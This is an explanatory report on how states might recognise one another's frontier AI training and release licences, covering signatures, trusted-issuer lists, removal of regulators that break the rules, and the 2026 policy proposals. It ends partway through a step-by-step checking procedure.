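# Deciding which authorities may issue frontier AI licences, and removing those that break the rules

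## What makes a frontier AI licence genuine, and why is that not enough?

A frontier AI licence is a regulator's permission to train or release a highly capable AI model. Each country could run its own licensing and ignore the others', but a company can build a model with offices in one country and computing power rented in another. If states want to honour one another's licences, someone in one country has to look at a licence from another and decide whether to act on it. As of December 2026, no group of states has such an arrangement. They would build one from digital signatures and lists of whose signatures to accept, which other fields have used for decades.

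Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, split frontier AI development into three stages that a government could license: assembling a large cluster of chips, training the model on it, and deploying the finished model. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. A single licence could also cover the whole process. The conditions could include secure facilities, regular tests for dangerous capabilities during training, and monitoring after release.

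Smith was writing about one country's government, but a regulator and a data centre can be in different countries. In one such case, a developer from country B wants to train a model in a data centre owned by a cloud provider in country A. It sends the provider a training licence signed by country B's regulator, but nobody at the provider has ever met anybody at the regulator. The regulator is the issuer, the authority that grants and signs licences. The provider is the relying party, which must decide whether to accept a licence. Another state could also be a relying party, as could a chip built to refuse large jobs without a licence. The licence is a short digital file that lists the developer's name, the data centre, a limit on the amount of computation, start and end dates, and the tests the developer has to pass along the way.

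### Keys and signatures

B's regulator first generates two linked numbers, a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it publishes. To sign the licence, the regulator's software computes a fingerprint of the file, a number of fixed length that changes if anyone alters even a comma. It then combines the fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature. The provider computes the fingerprint of the file it received and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches both the key and the fingerprint.

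A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, shows the arithmetic. Suppose the public key is the pair (3233, 17), the private key is 2753, and the licence's fingerprint is 2790. The regulator raises 2790 to the power 2753, divides by 3233 and keeps the remainder, 65, as the signature. The provider raises 65 to the power 17, divides by 3233 and gets a remainder of 2790, which matches the fingerprint it computed itself. If the developer had edited the ceiling on computation, the file would have a different fingerprint and the match would fail. Forging a signature requires the private key, which anyone who can factor 3233 into 53 and 61 can work out in a minute. Real RSA keys therefore use numbers of more than six hundred digits, which no published method can factor in practice.

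A successful signature check shows only that whoever signed this exact file had the private key that matches this public key. The provider still has to find out whose key it is.

### Root keys and lists

It is hard for a provider to confirm that the public key used to check a licence belongs to the regulator, because a developer could generate its own key pair, sign its own licence, and attach the public key with a note describing it as the regulator's. The usual remedy is a chain of signatures. A body that the provider already trusts signs a statement that a certain public key belongs to the regulator. The regulator uses the matching private key to sign a statement that a second public key belongs to its licensing desk, which signs licences day to day. The provider then checks the chain backwards, from the licence to the desk's key, then to the regulator's key, and finally to the trusted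 body's key.

The root key is at the top of the chain, so there is no higher key to sign it. The relying party trusts it from the start, and trust in all the other keys derives from it. The provider might receive the root key inside a piece of software or copy it from the annex to a treaty. Whoever controls the private half can introduce any issuer they like, so the holders have good reason to keep it off every network and use it only a few times a year. The layers of keys below the root make this possible. If the desk's key leaks, the regulator replaces that key and leaves the root unchanged.

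The provider can use the chain to identify whose key it has, but not to find out what B is entitled to license. For that it needs a trusted-issuer list, which is a signed list of the issuers whose licences count, with each issuer's keys, scope and status. An entry might name B's regulator and give the fingerprint of its key, its authority over training licences up to a stated amount of computation, and its status as "active" since 1 March. The provider's software fetches the list, checks its signature using the root key, and looks up B. The body that decides what goes on the list is called the list keeper. Who that should be is an open question, and one existing proposal would have an international body certify whole jurisdictions.

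The signature on a list stays valid even after the list is replaced. A copy of last year's list still passes the signature check, including its entry for a regulator that the list keeper has since removed. An attacker who can give the provider an old copy has in effect put that regulator back on the list. So each edition needs an issue date, a serial number and an expiry date, and the provider's software has to reject any edition that is out of date.

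### What the provider needs to know

With these arrangements in place, the provider can separate three questions that are easy to confuse when looking only at the licence: whether B signed it, whether B may issue licences of this kind, and whether B followed the agreed rules in this case.

A licence can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose B's regulator is on the list for release licences but has no authority over training. If it issues a training licence, the signature and chain will be valid, but the provider should still reject it. Software can catch this problem because the list has a field for scope. It can't tell from the file whether B followed the rules, because the file doesn't record what happened in B before the licence was signed.

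A licence is authentic if the named issuer signed it and nobody has altered it. Improper issuance means signing a licence that the agreed rules did not allow, and it can happen in at least four ways.

In one version of the story, thieves copy the licensing desk's private key from a badly secured server and sign a licence for a company that never applied. The signature passes the mathematical check, which depends on the key and not on who uses it. The licence is not even authentic, because B never signed it, but the provider cannot tell.

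In another case, nothing is stolen but the regulator is behind with its work. Its staff sign the licence on the basis of the developer's own two-page summary, although the rules require them to test the model for dangerous capabilities.

Or an official takes a bribe, raises the ceiling on computation tenfold, and signs at the usual desk in the usual way.

Or the government of B, determined that its leading developer must not fall behind foreign rivals, orders the regulator to license the training run without the tests, and everyone in B does as instructed.

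The provider in A receives the same kind of file each time, and its software reports that the signature is valid, the chain is complete, the issuer is on the list and the licence is within scope. Better cryptography would not help much, because stronger key protection would make the theft less likely but do nothing about the careless reviewer, the bribed official or the minister.

Who can be expected to correct an improper licence depends on how it came to be issued. A regulator that discovers its key has been stolen wants the world to know, so that others stop accepting the key. A government embarrassed by carelessness or bribery may hush it up, but has some reason to correct it. When issuing improper licences is national policy, the government has no such reason, so correction has to come from outside. Outsiders will also struggle to tell policy from carelessness, because a government that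 issues improper licences deliberately can always call an exposed one an oversight.

Results about dangerous capabilities are sensitive, so the provider, or A's own regulator, may only sometimes be able to see them on request. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July 2026 by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy analysed plans for a US evaluation body. They expected that such a body would soon produce findings that are national security assets, and that its access to unreleased models would make it a prime target for spies. No such regulator will send its files to a cloud company abroad. They also found no settled science of frontier assessment: models outgrow the benchmarks, results carry unreported uncertainty, and a certificate from one date doesn't hold for a system that keeps changing. Even an inspector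 with full access would therefore find it harder to tell a careless review from an honest judgement that turned out wrong.

### Where licensing stands in December 2026

The United States has come nearest to licensing frontier AI, although its executive order gives no power to license. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave the security agencies sixty days to build a classified process for testing what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then determines which models are "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer may ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials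 to choose those partners.

Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines in the United States, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. But under section 3(c) of the order Trump signed, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because another section preserves any authority agencies already have under other laws.

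The government soon used some of that other authority. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* recounts that in mid-June the Commerce Department directed Anthropic, a leading American developer, to bar foreign nationals from its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models. A small group of approved cyber defenders later regained access to Mythos. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to partners the government had approved. Dutch members of parliament asked whether European users had lost a frontier model purely because of a domestic American decision, with no European say and no right of appeal. Aerdts (2026), the state secretary for economic affairs and climate, replied that they had, and added that all users had lost access.

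Reddy takes these events as evidence that the "voluntary" system was never going to stay voluntary. The benchmark is classified, so a developer can only find out whether its model is covered by coming forward, and a say in choosing the trusted partners is commercially valuable. These incentives look real, but the Anthropic case is weaker evidence for them than it seems. The question in the Dutch parliament dated the shutdown to 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order and seven weeks before the framework was due, and attributed it to an export-control decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise lists the suspension among the administration's "other approaches". The case does show that a government without any licensing law can decide who may use a model, and that users in other countries then have nothing to check and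 nobody to appeal to.

The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system. Conner's open questions included which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A relying party abroad could verify an American signature in a fraction of a second, but the secrecy would leave it no way to find out what rules the signer was supposed to follow.

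On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed something firmer, an American standards body that would test frontier models for up to thirty days before release. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, and later as a condition of deploying in the United States. Three days afterwards Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis warned that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the arbiter of international standards. In October, however, the White House and some leading AI companies issued another voluntary text, a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation.

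Outside the United States, governments have asked for testing and common standards more readily than for licences. On 21 September 2026 the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland and Norway had initiated. It opened with signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, but none from the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the count at 21 countries when the Dutch government released its copy the next day. The leaders want companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could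 set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, but the word "licence" does not appear in the call.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council on 23 September that companies should need a licence for frontier AI, as they do for other critical technologies, and should have to carry liability insurance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*). It was reportedly the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio also wants companies to monitor and report all security incidents. The licence Bengio proposes could be purely national. But the question of whose licence counts abroad comes up much sooner for AI than for nuclear plants, one of the comparisons in Stanciuc's report, because a training run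 can move to wherever the chips are, while a nuclear plant stays where its regulator is.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), available on Government.nl, is the closest governments have come to addressing that question. The leaders of nine countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed it on 9 November, along with nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The word "recognized" leaves room for one country to rely on another's standards, but the declaration contains no procedure for recognition and no list of competent authorities. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. Even if country A recognised country B's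 standards, it might not trust B's regulator to apply them. No system of mutually accepted frontier AI licences exists, and none of these texts would oblige a cloud provider in A to accept or refuse a licence from B.

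## Who would decide which regulators may issue licences?

Somebody has to keep the list that a cloud provider in country A uses to look up country B's regulator. People who write about AI governance rarely discuss lists and keys, but most of their plans imply some kind of list keeper, and they disagree on who it should be. Some researchers would set up an international organisation for the job, and others would not let any country issue licences alone. In plans published in the summer of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI lean towards a group of allies led by the United States, or American rules for the American market.

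### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, meaning countries together with their regulators, rather than companies or AI projects. The organisation would decide whether a country regulates well enough, and that country would decide whether to license each developer there.

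A country would receive a certificate only if its laws contained the agreed standards and its authorities could enforce them reliably. The enforcement test resembles one that the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, uses for its rules against money laundering. FATF's assessors read a country's laws and then judge separately whether it achieves eleven "immediate outcomes". FATF puts countries with weak measures on a "grey" or a "black" list.

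The standards could require every certified country to issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need the first for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Trager and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a training run. The developer would have to tell the regulator in advance how it planned to train the model, on what data and on which hardware, and either the developer or an outside evaluator would assess the risks. The regulator would be able to check that the training took place on that hardware, and would control access to the finished model. The second licence would be for the company, and would depend on its security and whether it had followed the rules in the past. The third would be for anyone running a data centre with more than about a thousand high-end chips.

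When a company licensed in one country buys computing power in another, the data centre licence is the main means of enforcement. Its holder may not sell computing power to an unlicensed company or for an unlicensed project, and must report customers who train frontier models. A provider in country A that knowingly accepted a dubious licence from country B would risk losing its own. A's regulator would then have to tell the provider which foreign licences count, and the obvious basis for this is the organisation's register of certified countries.

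Certified states, rather than the organisation itself, would penalise uncertified countries. They would refuse to import goods whose supply chains contain AI from those countries, and could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to them. Groups of states already run similar export controls for missile parts and chemicals, with a "no undercut" policy that stops buyers from turning to a more willing exporter.

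The plan has an optional, stronger version, in which a state would have to write these trade limits into its own law before it could get a certificate. Punishing a rule-breaker usually hurts the punisher too, so each government would rather another did it, and often none does. Under the stronger version, if the organisation withdrew state B's certificate, chip exports from state A to B would become illegal without any new decision in A. A's government would have to change the law to spare B. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most treaties fail to produce their intended effects and that those enforced through trade and finance do best. Trager and colleagues also acknowledge that the stronger version would be harder to launch, and that if a few large markets left, the remaining members could drop the requirement one after another.

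The import ban looks harder to enforce than the export ban. Customs officers can count chips, but nobody can tell by looking at a new drug or a piece of accounting software whether a model from an uncertified country helped to design it. Trager and colleagues concede that governments find software harder to control than physical goods.

They are least definite about who would run the organisation. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council all want to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, which makes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) easier to govern. They share no such interest in AI regulation, and some might use inspections to learn a rival's secrets. It is therefore unclear whether the organisation should belong to the UN. It could instead be an independent non-profit like ICANN, which administers the internet's domain names without a treaty. Critics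 say ICANN lacks legitimate oversight. Another option is a public-private partnership like Gavi, the vaccine alliance, whose governing body includes governments, companies and charities.

Trager and colleagues look to the IAEA as a model for the board, because it reserves seats for whichever states are currently most advanced in the technology. They also list weighted votes, permanent seats and consensus, which in practice tends to favour the powerful. Without extra influence, the leading AI states might not join. But the states with the biggest AI industries have the most licences to grant and the most reason to grant them quickly. Any of these rules would give those states the largest say over whose licences count.

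The harder problem is that the organisation would see little of a national regulator's work directly. Trager and colleagues propose keeping international staff away from the most advanced developers, because inspectors would pick up technical secrets and might leak them. National regulators would do the inspecting instead and act as a "firewall". A country with a frontier developer would probably accept no other version, but the organisation would then have to judge B's regulator from B's laws, B's own reports and whatever results are visible from abroad. It would notice if the regulator had no technical staff, but it would have much more trouble noticing that a minister had ordered a competent regulator to skip the tests on one training run.

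Three measures could partly remedy this. The organisation could track where AI chips are and who owns them. States could brief its head privately, as some have done with intelligence at the IAEA. The organisation could also monitor companies directly when their home government asks, which would mainly help countries too small to build their own regulator. Trager and colleagues support outside monitoring by quoting Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared its inspections to those of a lift company and said that a sign reporting an inspection by the owner of the house would be less credible. Under their plan, though, the countries with the most dangerous AI would still inspect their own companies.

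Probably few regulators could pass the enforcement test today. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information up to the end of August to assess how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and compliance. Fewer than 30 per cent, so at most seven countries, had relatively stable arrangements for controlling how developers deploy a model, or for reporting incidents. The conference is based in Beijing, but one of the project's three leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, also co-wrote the certification proposal. The sample isn't a ranking, and public documents may miss classified testing. Even so, the certifying organisation would have to either start with a very short list or certify regulators that cannot check what they approve.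 An article in Lawfare warned that even within a single country, a technically incompetent licensing agency could leave critical gaps.

FATF's record is a fair guide to how much certification can achieve. According to Trager and colleagues, 76 per cent of countries complied with its forty recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. They add that trends in money laundering are inherently hard to assess. Pressure from a list can evidently change countries' laws, but it is much less clear that it reduces money laundering.

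### Two inspectors at every training run

A certified country can still break the rules on purpose. Under the draft agreement described in MIRI's *Summary*, no government could do so alone, because approving a training run would take more than one government. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with current methods to end in catastrophe. Its Technical Governance Team published the full draft in November 2025. The United States and China would be the first two parties to the agreement.

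The agreement would ban any training above 10²⁴ operations, the point at which Trager and colleagues suggested licensing should begin. About 30 models had passed ten times that figure by 2025, so any training still allowed would be well behind that year's frontier. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would be allowed but supervised. The developer would report its code, its data and the expected amount of computation to a new Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would examine the data on site under supervision. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the facility, would each have to approve the run. The technical body would monitor the run and could pause it. To make hiding difficult, the parties would move every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth of hardware, into monitored facilities.

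Suppose any one inspector would wrongly approve a dangerous training run one time in fifty. If two inspectors must approve it and they judge independently, both would wrongly approve it only one time in 2,500. Inspectors from rival governments are about as independent as inspectors can be, and neither has a motive to approve the other side's project without scrutiny. Requiring both approvals would also stop a government from licensing improperly as a matter of policy, which certification might never detect. Engineers can build the same rule into cryptographic keys, so that a chip executes only instructions that several states have signed.

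But an inspector who can block a dangerous run might also block a harmless one because it belongs to a competitor. The Executive Council, at the top of the structure, has a similar conflict of interest. Its only initial members are the United States and China. It approves short-notice inspections, oversees the technical body and confirms violations, after which it can demand more monitoring, make a state give up hardware or call for sanctions. Because the Council acts by unanimous consent, either country can veto a finding against itself.

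Most of the remedies for that lie outside the council. Each of the two governments commits to using its own intelligence services to verify compliance. A signatory with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may respond by itself, starting with measures such as trade restrictions and visa bans. As a last resort, it may take narrowly targeted cyber or military action, which the council would review. A state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice, during which the others make sure it cannot keep the means to build superintelligence. These measures have little in common with removing a regulator from a list, and the list itself may not survive if trust between the two main parties fails.

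A related draft uses majority voting instead. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by two leading figures at MIRI, would create an agency with a fifteen-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and elected states would hold the other ten. Each member would have one vote and no veto. A quorum would be two-thirds of the council, or ten members, so six votes could carry most decisions. Only parties to the treaty could run the kinds of AI infrastructure that need international supervision. This council could act against a great power where the two-member council could not, which makes it hard to imagine Washington or Beijing ratifying the treaty.

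To the objection that governments lack the political will, MIRI replies that support for a policy is often missing until it suddenly appears, and that a near miss or a surge of public feeling could quickly produce it. That is a reason to have a draft ready, but it isn't evidence that the support will appear. MIRI also outlines a more gradual approach, in which the two countries first set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

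Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared non-proliferation, verification and an international monopoly on advanced AI, and concluded that it was too soon to tell which was most feasible. Trager is also the lead author of the certification proposal.

### An agency that monitors national regulators

An international body could also monitor national regulators without certifying them or taking part in their decisions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) suggests that governments could use computing power as the trigger for requiring risk assessments and approval before training, reports on how customers use data centres, and a further check before release. An International AI Agency could then harmonise and monitor these national regimes. Belfield discusses the agency alongside two other international institutions, one modelled on the Non-Proliferation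 Treaty for nuclear weapons and the other a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies.

With a monitoring agency, work can begin before anyone has agreed on who is fit to issue licences. Countries write similar rules, the agency reports on how they apply them, and every other government can read the reports. Over a few years, these reports would provide the evidence that a list keeper needs. But if the agency only monitors, a regulator that gets a bad report keeps its licensing role and its signing key, so some other body or government has to decide that its licences no longer count.

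Trager and colleagues had already described the problems with nuclear precedents. The inspections they discuss check only what countries without nuclear weapons have declared, and leave out the countries with the most advanced programmes. When the IAEA finds a violation, it can refer the case to the Security Council, but the process there is highly political and too slow to keep up with changes in AI. AI also comes mainly from private companies, whereas governments developed the first nuclear technology.

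An agency also needs something to monitor. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) is more doubtful, pointing out that inspectors can walk around an aircraft or an enrichment plant, while outsiders see little of the data centres where developers train models. Even a perfect audit would show only what a regulator had done, not who has the authority to revoke its power to issue licences.

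### A club of allies

A small group of states could skip the international organisation and agree to honour one another's licences. Under mutual recognition, country A examines country B's regulator once and, if satisfied, treats B's licences as its own from then on. Ten countries doing this in pairs would need 45 agreements, so a larger group will want a joint list of approved regulators and a way to vote on it. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, runs a similar system. The bodies that test products review one another's work and, as Trager and colleagues describe it, the rules forbid countries from repeating a test, so that nobody can use extra tests for political ends.

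Trager and colleagues prefer a global system but make a good case for clubs. Allies share secrets with each other more readily, and when they won't share, they are more likely to take each other's word. That eases a problem with global certification, which is that the certifier cannot look at the evidence. A smaller group can also agree sooner. But a club has less legitimacy, because countries that had no part in writing the rules have less reason to obey them. A club could still come first and grow into something wider, and its existence might push other countries to agree.

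In June 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that democracies form a coalition to share chips and chipmaking equipment among themselves and deny them to their adversaries. Members would coordinate their safety rules so that a company would face compatible standards in every member country. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and gradually admit other states that were "prepared to meet the coalition's standards". Each nation would keep full authority over its own affairs.

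Those last two conditions are in tension. Somebody has to decide whether a candidate meets the standards, and later whether it still does, but Amodei proposes no body or vote for this. The conditions of membership also go far beyond licensing, since members would have to reject AI-powered repression, defend one another and cooperate on economic policy. There are reasons for these requirements, but they mean that a democracy with a careless AI regulator could be a member while an autocracy with a scrupulous one was not. A cloud provider that used the membership list to decide which licence issuers to trust would be relying on a list that wasn't designed to assess regulators.

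Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a looser arrangement in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) quotes his plan for a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". If a company can qualify directly, its admission may not depend on a licence from its home regulator, and the forum would judge developers as well as governments. According to SiliconANGLE, participants would include government representatives and independent technical experts. It is still unclear how the rules would be enforced. SiliconANGLE reports that analysts writing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, urged the G7 to accept the industry's offer to help set standards only if the resulting agreement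 was enforceable.

Each member of a club of regulators needs a regulator, and the Americans have not agreed on theirs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compared OpenAI's blueprint with the framework that Anthropic published eight days later. Under OpenAI's plan the evaluator cannot block a model, while under Anthropic's the government can block or reverse its release. A foreign provider that received the result of an OpenAI-style evaluation would learn that someone had tested the model, but not that anyone had permitted it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would also let the government authorise and inspect private evaluators, so foreigners would have to trust the judgement of those organisations too.

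Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all want independent testing before release, American leadership, and a single body that sets standards, certifies compliance and restricts access to models it judges too dangerous. They do agree on the broad direction, but "a single body" fits Amodei's proposal only loosely, since it relies on private evaluators and sovereign coalition partners. Some influential Americans want no such body. Fortune (2026) quotes David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objecting to "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans get driving licences. Sacks expects long queues for testing and approval, and a handicap against China, which he thinks will not adopt the same constraints. If his view prevails, the United States, which is supposed to lead the club, will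 have no licensing authority to put on the club's list.

Mutual recognition also weakens the check as the club grows. In the earlier example, any one regulator would wrongly approve the dangerous run one time in fifty. If ten regulators recognise one another's licences and the developer can apply to all of them, the chance that at least one approves is about 18 per cent. The figure would be lower in practice because allies share methods and so tend to make the same mistakes, and not every developer can apply to several regulators. But a club is roughly as strict as its most lenient member, and each new member may be more lenient than the existing ones.

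American leadership has its own drawback, which became visible after a Commerce Department order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Writing for Brookings, a former acting US commerce secretary reports that foreign diplomats were already frustrated because only American participants could join the early review of Mythos. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, called the cut-off "another wake-up call" for Europe. Some 46 countries are now putting public money into about 135 projects to build their own AI. Governments have several motives for such projects, so the numbers don't measure distrust of Washington, but they do suggest that junior members of a club have a reason to prepare to do without it if it can withdraw their access at will.

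### Every importer for itself

If no club or organisation emerges, each state can still decide which foreign approvals to accept, or accept none. Demis Hassabis's proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* comes close to accepting none. Models would eventually have to pass an American standards body's tests before release in the United States, and this requirement could apply whatever their country of origin. The body would resemble FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. It would define frontier models by their scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks, whereas Trager and colleagues and MIRI define them by the amount of computation.

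Under that plan, the United States would in effect recognise only its own regulator, so a British or Japanese licence would not allow a developer to release a model there. The plan needs no treaty or agreement about other regulators' competence, and the size of the American market would give it force immediately. Hassabis hopes it would become a starting point for shared international standards. However, it covers only release, so a developer could train a dangerous model in a country without licensing, and the American body would not learn of it until the developer sought American customers.

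Trager and colleagues expect some states to run their own checks alongside an international organisation, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does with foreign aviation authorities. A leading state might have information about dangerous models that it won't share with an international body, and it could act on that information alone. They warn that national checks might make the shared certificate less valuable. They think world trade rules would permit restrictions based on such checks, provided governments don't use safety to disguise protectionism, though lawyers still debate whether those rules cover AI.

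A private body could also keep the list. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report in September that the three companies had first asked for federal oversight and were now planning their own authority, modelled on FINRA. OpenAI has committed to building voluntary standards with other developers while it presses Congress for mandatory rules. Private bodies can move faster than treaties, but they invite the suspicion that the industry is choosing its own regulators. Trager and colleagues point to the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and has tried to address this problem by dividing its general assembly into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power.

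Cloud providers could also keep their own lists of recognised regulators, and would have to if governments gave them no instructions. Browser makers have long kept similar lists of the authorities trusted to certify websites. But Google sells computing power and also builds frontier models, so it would be deciding whether to recognise the regulators that license its competitors. A smaller provider would lose customers by refusing to recognise a regulator, so it would be tempted to be lenient. Separate lists also make removing a regulator less effective. If providers in country A stop accepting country B's licences but those in country C continue, B's developers will train in C.

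The proposers have thought harder about how to let a regulator in than about how to throw one out.

| Design | Who admits an issuer | Who removes it | What a removed issuer's country or developers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified jurisdictions (Trager and colleagues) | An international organisation, after testing the country's laws and its capacity to enforce them | The same organisation, by withdrawing the certificate; no voting procedure proposed | Sales of AI-related goods to certified countries, and possibly purchases of chips from them |
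| US–China agreement (MIRI) | Nobody gets standing permission; American and Chinese inspectors both approve each run | Either inspector can refuse a run; the council must be unanimous to confirm a violation | The training run; after a confirmed violation, possibly hardware and trade |
| Monitoring agency (Belfield) | Each state sets up its own regulator, and the agency harmonises and monitors | The state itself, if the agency only monitors | Reputation, and whatever other states decide to withhold |
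| Coalition of democracies (Amodei) | Presumably the existing members | Presumably the other members; no procedure proposed | Shared chips, chipmaking equipment and the other benefits of membership |
| US-led forum (Altman, quoted by Lehane) | Presumably the forum, which could admit companies as well as nations | Presumably the forum | Access to the technology that the forum makes available |
| American standards body (Hassabis) | No foreign issuer needed; the body tests each model | No issuer to remove; the body fails the model | The American market, for that model |
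| Separate lists | Each importing state or cloud provider | The same state or provider | That one market, or that one provider's computers |

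## Who holds the root key, and how many must sign a change to the list?

The body that keeps the list of trusted regulators must sign each edition, and cloud providers must know in advance whose signatures to accept. The simplest arrangement is one body with one key, but then a single thief, or a government pressuring that body, could change whose licences count in every country that uses the list. Alternatively, several parties could hold keys, with a minimum number required to sign each edition. This makes theft much less dangerous, but a few key holders could block changes to the list by being unavailable or refusing to sign.

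### One root or a list of keys

In a hierarchy of keys, the root holder signs a separate certificate for each regulator's key, valid for perhaps three years. B's regulator sends its certificate with every licence. The provider can check both with only the root's public key, even without an internet connection.

In a list design, each regulator generates its own key, and the list keeper uses the root key to sign one list of all the keys rather than issuing a certificate for each. The keeper publishes a new edition whenever the list changes. A regulator's key can appear on several lists with different keepers, so two groups of states that disagree about regulator B can both still accept regulator C. The European Union uses a layered version, in which one signed list points to each member country's own list.

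The difference matters most when someone has to remove B. In the hierarchy, the root holder can't take back the certificate that B's regulator holds. It has to publish a signed revocation notice, and every provider has to check for that notice before accepting a licence. A provider that doesn't check, or whose connection has been blocked, may go on accepting B's licences until the certificate expires. Certificates that last only a month would shorten that period, but somebody would then have to sign a new one for every regulator every month.

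With a list, the keeper removes B by publishing an edition that leaves it out. Similarly, in The Update Framework, a specification for protecting software updates, whoever granted a key its authority revokes it by signing a new file that omits the grant. The provider accepts only regulators on the current edition, so it needs that edition but doesn't need to find a notice about B. If updates stop arriving, a provider in the hierarchy may keep accepting B, while a provider using a list accepts no regulators once its list expires. That is probably better for dangerous training runs, but an outage at the list keeper's office would then delay legitimate runs all over the world.

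In either design, a removed regulator's licences can still pass the provider's check if another trusted issuer has vouched for its key. Suppose C's regulator signed a certificate for B's key (a cross-signature) two years ago, when the two were on good terms. The root holder then revokes its certificate for B, so B's developer sends the provider a licence with C's certificate attached. The provider's software follows the chain from the licence to B's key, then to C's key and the root, and finds every signature valid. The revocation notice covers only the root holder's certificate for B's key, not the one from C, which C's officials may have forgotten they signed.

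If regulators on the list can vouch for other regulators, deleting one grant of authority to a regulator's key leaves any other grant to that key in force. The Update Framework, for example, lets a key holder pass on all or part of its authority, and the recipient can pass it on again.

The list keeper can make this harder. It could allow regulators to vouch only for their own licensing desks, which would make C's certificate for B invalid, but C could still sign the key of B's licensing desk and describe the desk as its own. The list could also include the fingerprints of B's old keys, with an instruction to reject any chain that contains them, but B could then generate new keys and ask C to sign those. By that point C is helping B deliberately, and the list keeper has to be willing to act against C as well.

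### Checking the list, step by step

Suppose there are five key holders, at least three of whom must sign each edition of the list, and the provider has stored edition 41 when a licence arrives from B. The provider's software could go through nine steps. The first five follow the procedure in The Update Framework, and the last four apply the list to the licence.

1. Note the time, and use it for every expiry check that follows, so that a list can't expire halfway through.
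2. Fetch any changes to the key holders' own keys. Accept a change only if enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones signed it.
3. Fetch the newest edition of the list and count the valid signatures. At least three must come from different authorised keys, and two signatures from one key count once.
4. Compare edition numbers. Reject anything below 41, even if the signatures are good.
5. Check that the edition's expiry date is still in the future.
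6. Look for the fingerprint of B's key on the list. The name isn't enough, because anyone can type B's name into a file.
7. Check that B's status was "active" when its regulator signed the licence.
8. Check that B's scope covers a training run of this size.
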